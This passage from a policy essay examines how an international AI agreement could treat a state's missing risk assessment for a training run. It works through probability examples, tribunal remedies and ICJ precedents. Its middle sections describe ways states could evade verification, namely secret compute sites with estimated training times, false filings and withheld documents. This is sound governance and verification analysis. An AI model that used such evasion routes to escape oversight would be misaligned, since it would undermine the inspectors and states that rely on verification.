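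More evidence could change that. Suppose that A also turns the inspectors away, and that guilty governments do this half the time but compliant ones only 5 per cent of the time. The 60 per cent then rises to about 94 per cent, and the 27 per cent to about 79 per cent. This assumes that the two refusals are independent, which they may not be. A government that fears foreign spies might withhold the file and bar the inspectors for the same innocent reason, and B would then be counting one fact twice.

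### What should follow from a missing file?

Weaker evidence should lead to milder consequences. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) makes this point about software that looks for forbidden AI use in academic papers. A weak test may be acceptable if an editor uses it only to decide which papers to read first, but a journal needs a much better one before it opens a misconduct case.

The next table applies this to the 80 compliant sites in the example. It assumes that half of the compliant sites without a file can use their computer logs to show what they were running, that no guilty site can, and that a tribunal decides on the balance of probabilities.

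| Consequence | What it deters | Compliant sites affected if 10% lack a file | Compliant sites affected if 40% lack a file |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Breach only | Careless filing | None wrongly | None wrongly |
| Inspection | Banned runs at known sites | 8 inspected needlessly | 32 inspected needlessly |
| Adverse inference | Withholding a damaging file | 4 wrongly found guilty | None |
| Rebuttable presumption | Keeping no records | 4 wrongly found guilty | 16 wrongly found guilty |
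| Suspension | Starting before the study is finished | 8 delayed | 32 delayed |

Finding these states in breach would be fair, since they did fail to file a risk assessment. But it would do little to deter a government that thinks a banned training run is worth the risk. When the Court found that Costa Rica had built a road without the required environmental assessment, it only declared the breach, and Costa Rica kept the road.

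Adverse inference and presumption have the same effect when nearly all sites file a risk assessment, but not when many don't. A tribunal that may draw an adverse inference can take into account that many innocent sites have no file. Once half of those innocent sites have cleared themselves, 12 guilty and 16 innocent sites remain. Each is more likely innocent than guilty, so without other evidence the tribunal finds against none of them and the guilty sites escape. Under a presumption, the tribunal must find against all 28, and 16 of those findings would be wrong.

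That favours an inference over a presumption, at least until the Agency knows how reliably states file their risk assessments. A presumption would be easier to defend on a narrower point, such as how much computing a site used, because the operator should have logs that settle it.

Inspection and suspension affect more innocent sites, but both are easy to undo. Inspectors can clear a site within days, and the operator can end a suspension by filing the risk assessment. Rivals could use the procedure to slow each other down, so paragraph 5 lets a run start if the panel misses its deadline.

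### Hidden runs, false files and slow courts

A government planning a banned run could get around the clause by using a secret site. No return would be overdue because the site was never declared, so there would be nothing from which to draw an inference. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that, with active concealment, nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. At the chip speed in MIRI's draft, 10,000 of these could perform 10^24 operations in little more than a day at full speed, and 100,000 could perform 10^26 in about twelve days. Real training would be slower, but it could still finish before anyone noticed.

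The clause cannot solve this problem by itself. It can make known sites hard to misuse, so a government that wants to cheat has to build a secret one, and the chips, electricity and staff it needs could each lead to its discovery. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that controlling the supply of new chips is more robust than searching for hidden buildings, because few companies make the chips. If inspectors find an undeclared site, they have better evidence than any missing file, because an operator is much less likely to overlook ten thousand chips than to forget a return.

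A cheat can also file a false document. In the example, 40 per cent of the guilty sites already do so. If 90 per cent did, guilty and compliant sites would lack files equally often, and B could no longer use a missing file to tell them apart. The agreement would still gain something, because a false file commits named people to statements that inspectors can check. If a file describes the site as disconnected from the internet and the logs show a connection, the false statement is stronger evidence than a missing file would have been.

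Inadequate files are a harder problem. The panel can treat a file without the required contents as missing, but it may struggle with one that is long, honest and unconvincing, such as Anthropic's 186-page risk report, which did not satisfy METR. An inference from a missing file is useful against governments that write nothing, but much less useful against companies whose reasoning is weak.

Governments may refuse to hand over such files, since they could reveal trade secrets or military capabilities. Secrecy has damaged arms control before. The treaty against biological weapons still has no standing system of verification, partly because negotiators could not agree on commercial confidentiality and biodefence research, according to an article in War on the Rocks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that the body that examines American stockbrokers,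 which some proposals would copy for AI, has never produced findings that were national security assets, whereas an AI examiner might.

States could reduce the risk by depositing only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the document's text, which changes if anyone alters a word. The document would stay in A, where the panel would read it under supervision and could use the hash to confirm that nobody had rewritten it since the deposit. MIRI's draft has similar safeguards, with logged access and a ban on inspectors removing data. These arrangements would not work before the ICJ, whose Statute gives the other side a copy of every document, so the agreement would need its own tribunal.

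The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040, would go further and make all AI research public. That would remove many of the secrets, but the leading countries would have to give up much of their advantage. An exemption for national security would be worse than either solution, because it would make every missing AI file as ambiguous as the naval orders that the United Kingdom withheld in *Corfu Channel*.

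The assessors' independence matters too, because a developer that chooses and pays its assessor can expect a favourable report. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares such assessors to the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. The Agency could collect the fees and assign the assessors itself. That would not protect the assessors from pressure by their own governments, so the panel needs members from both sides.

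Courts are also much slower than AI developers. The ICJ ruled on Costa Rica's road five years after construction began, by which time an AI company might have trained several generations of models. The clause therefore leaves suspension and inspection to the Agency, so they would take effect within days. A tribunal would later decide who had broken the agreement and what they owed. The tribunal could also correct the Agency's mistakes, though compensation might not make up for a delay in a competitive market.

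Finally, the states that matter most may refuse to let any tribunal judge them. The MIRI team's answer is to make membership valuable by allowing only parties to operate large numbers of AI chips. This might persuade a country that imports its chips, but it would put little pressure on the United States or China. MIRI's draft also leaves disputes to a council on which each of them has a veto.

Between those two, a missing risk assessment might matter most outside court. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows two roles from computer security, a "Prover" that tries to demonstrate its compliance and a "Verifier" that checks it. Even if no judge can compel a government to act as Prover, it has a reason to do so, because a rival that suspects cheating will stop complying. Each government could do the calculation in the example for itself.

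### Where the comparison with rivers fails

No one disputed that Costa Rica had built a road. The missing EIA raised the question of whether the road was dangerous, and Nicaragua still had to show what the road had done to the river. In an AI agreement, the first dispute would often be about whether a banned run had happened at all. That is a fact about the accused state's own conduct, and its records can settle it, so the case would be closer to *Diallo* than to *Pulp Mills*. An inference from missing records is easier to justify there than in the dead-fish example. Such an inference would not help B prove that a model from A had shut down its hospitals, because a missing file is not evidence of where an attack came from.

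B would also have much less evidence of its own. Argentina could sample the water on its side of the river and compare the results with limits that both countries had agreed. With AI, nothing has to cross the border during training before the model does harm, so B would have nothing to measure at home. This makes the case for requiring records stronger for AI than for rivers, but it also makes it more tempting to read too much into missing records.

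Another difference is that a state may be unable to undo a mistake with AI. In 2006 the Court let Uruguay keep building its mills at its own risk, partly because Uruguay accepted that it might have to dismantle them. But Scher and colleagues note that once a developer has openly released a model, it is not feasible to stop people from using it. A state that trained a model first and argued its case afterwards would therefore be placing much of the risk on others. This is a reason to rely more on suspension before a training run starts than on compensation afterwards.

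States also compete less over rivers than over AI. When Uruguay's paperwork was late, Argentina had no reason to rush its own pulp mill into operation. If B wrongly concludes that A is secretly training a banned model, B may restart its own training runs or, under a treaty like MIRI's, consider an attack. In the example with good filing, 8 of the 20 sites without a file are innocent, so B should send inspectors before doing either.
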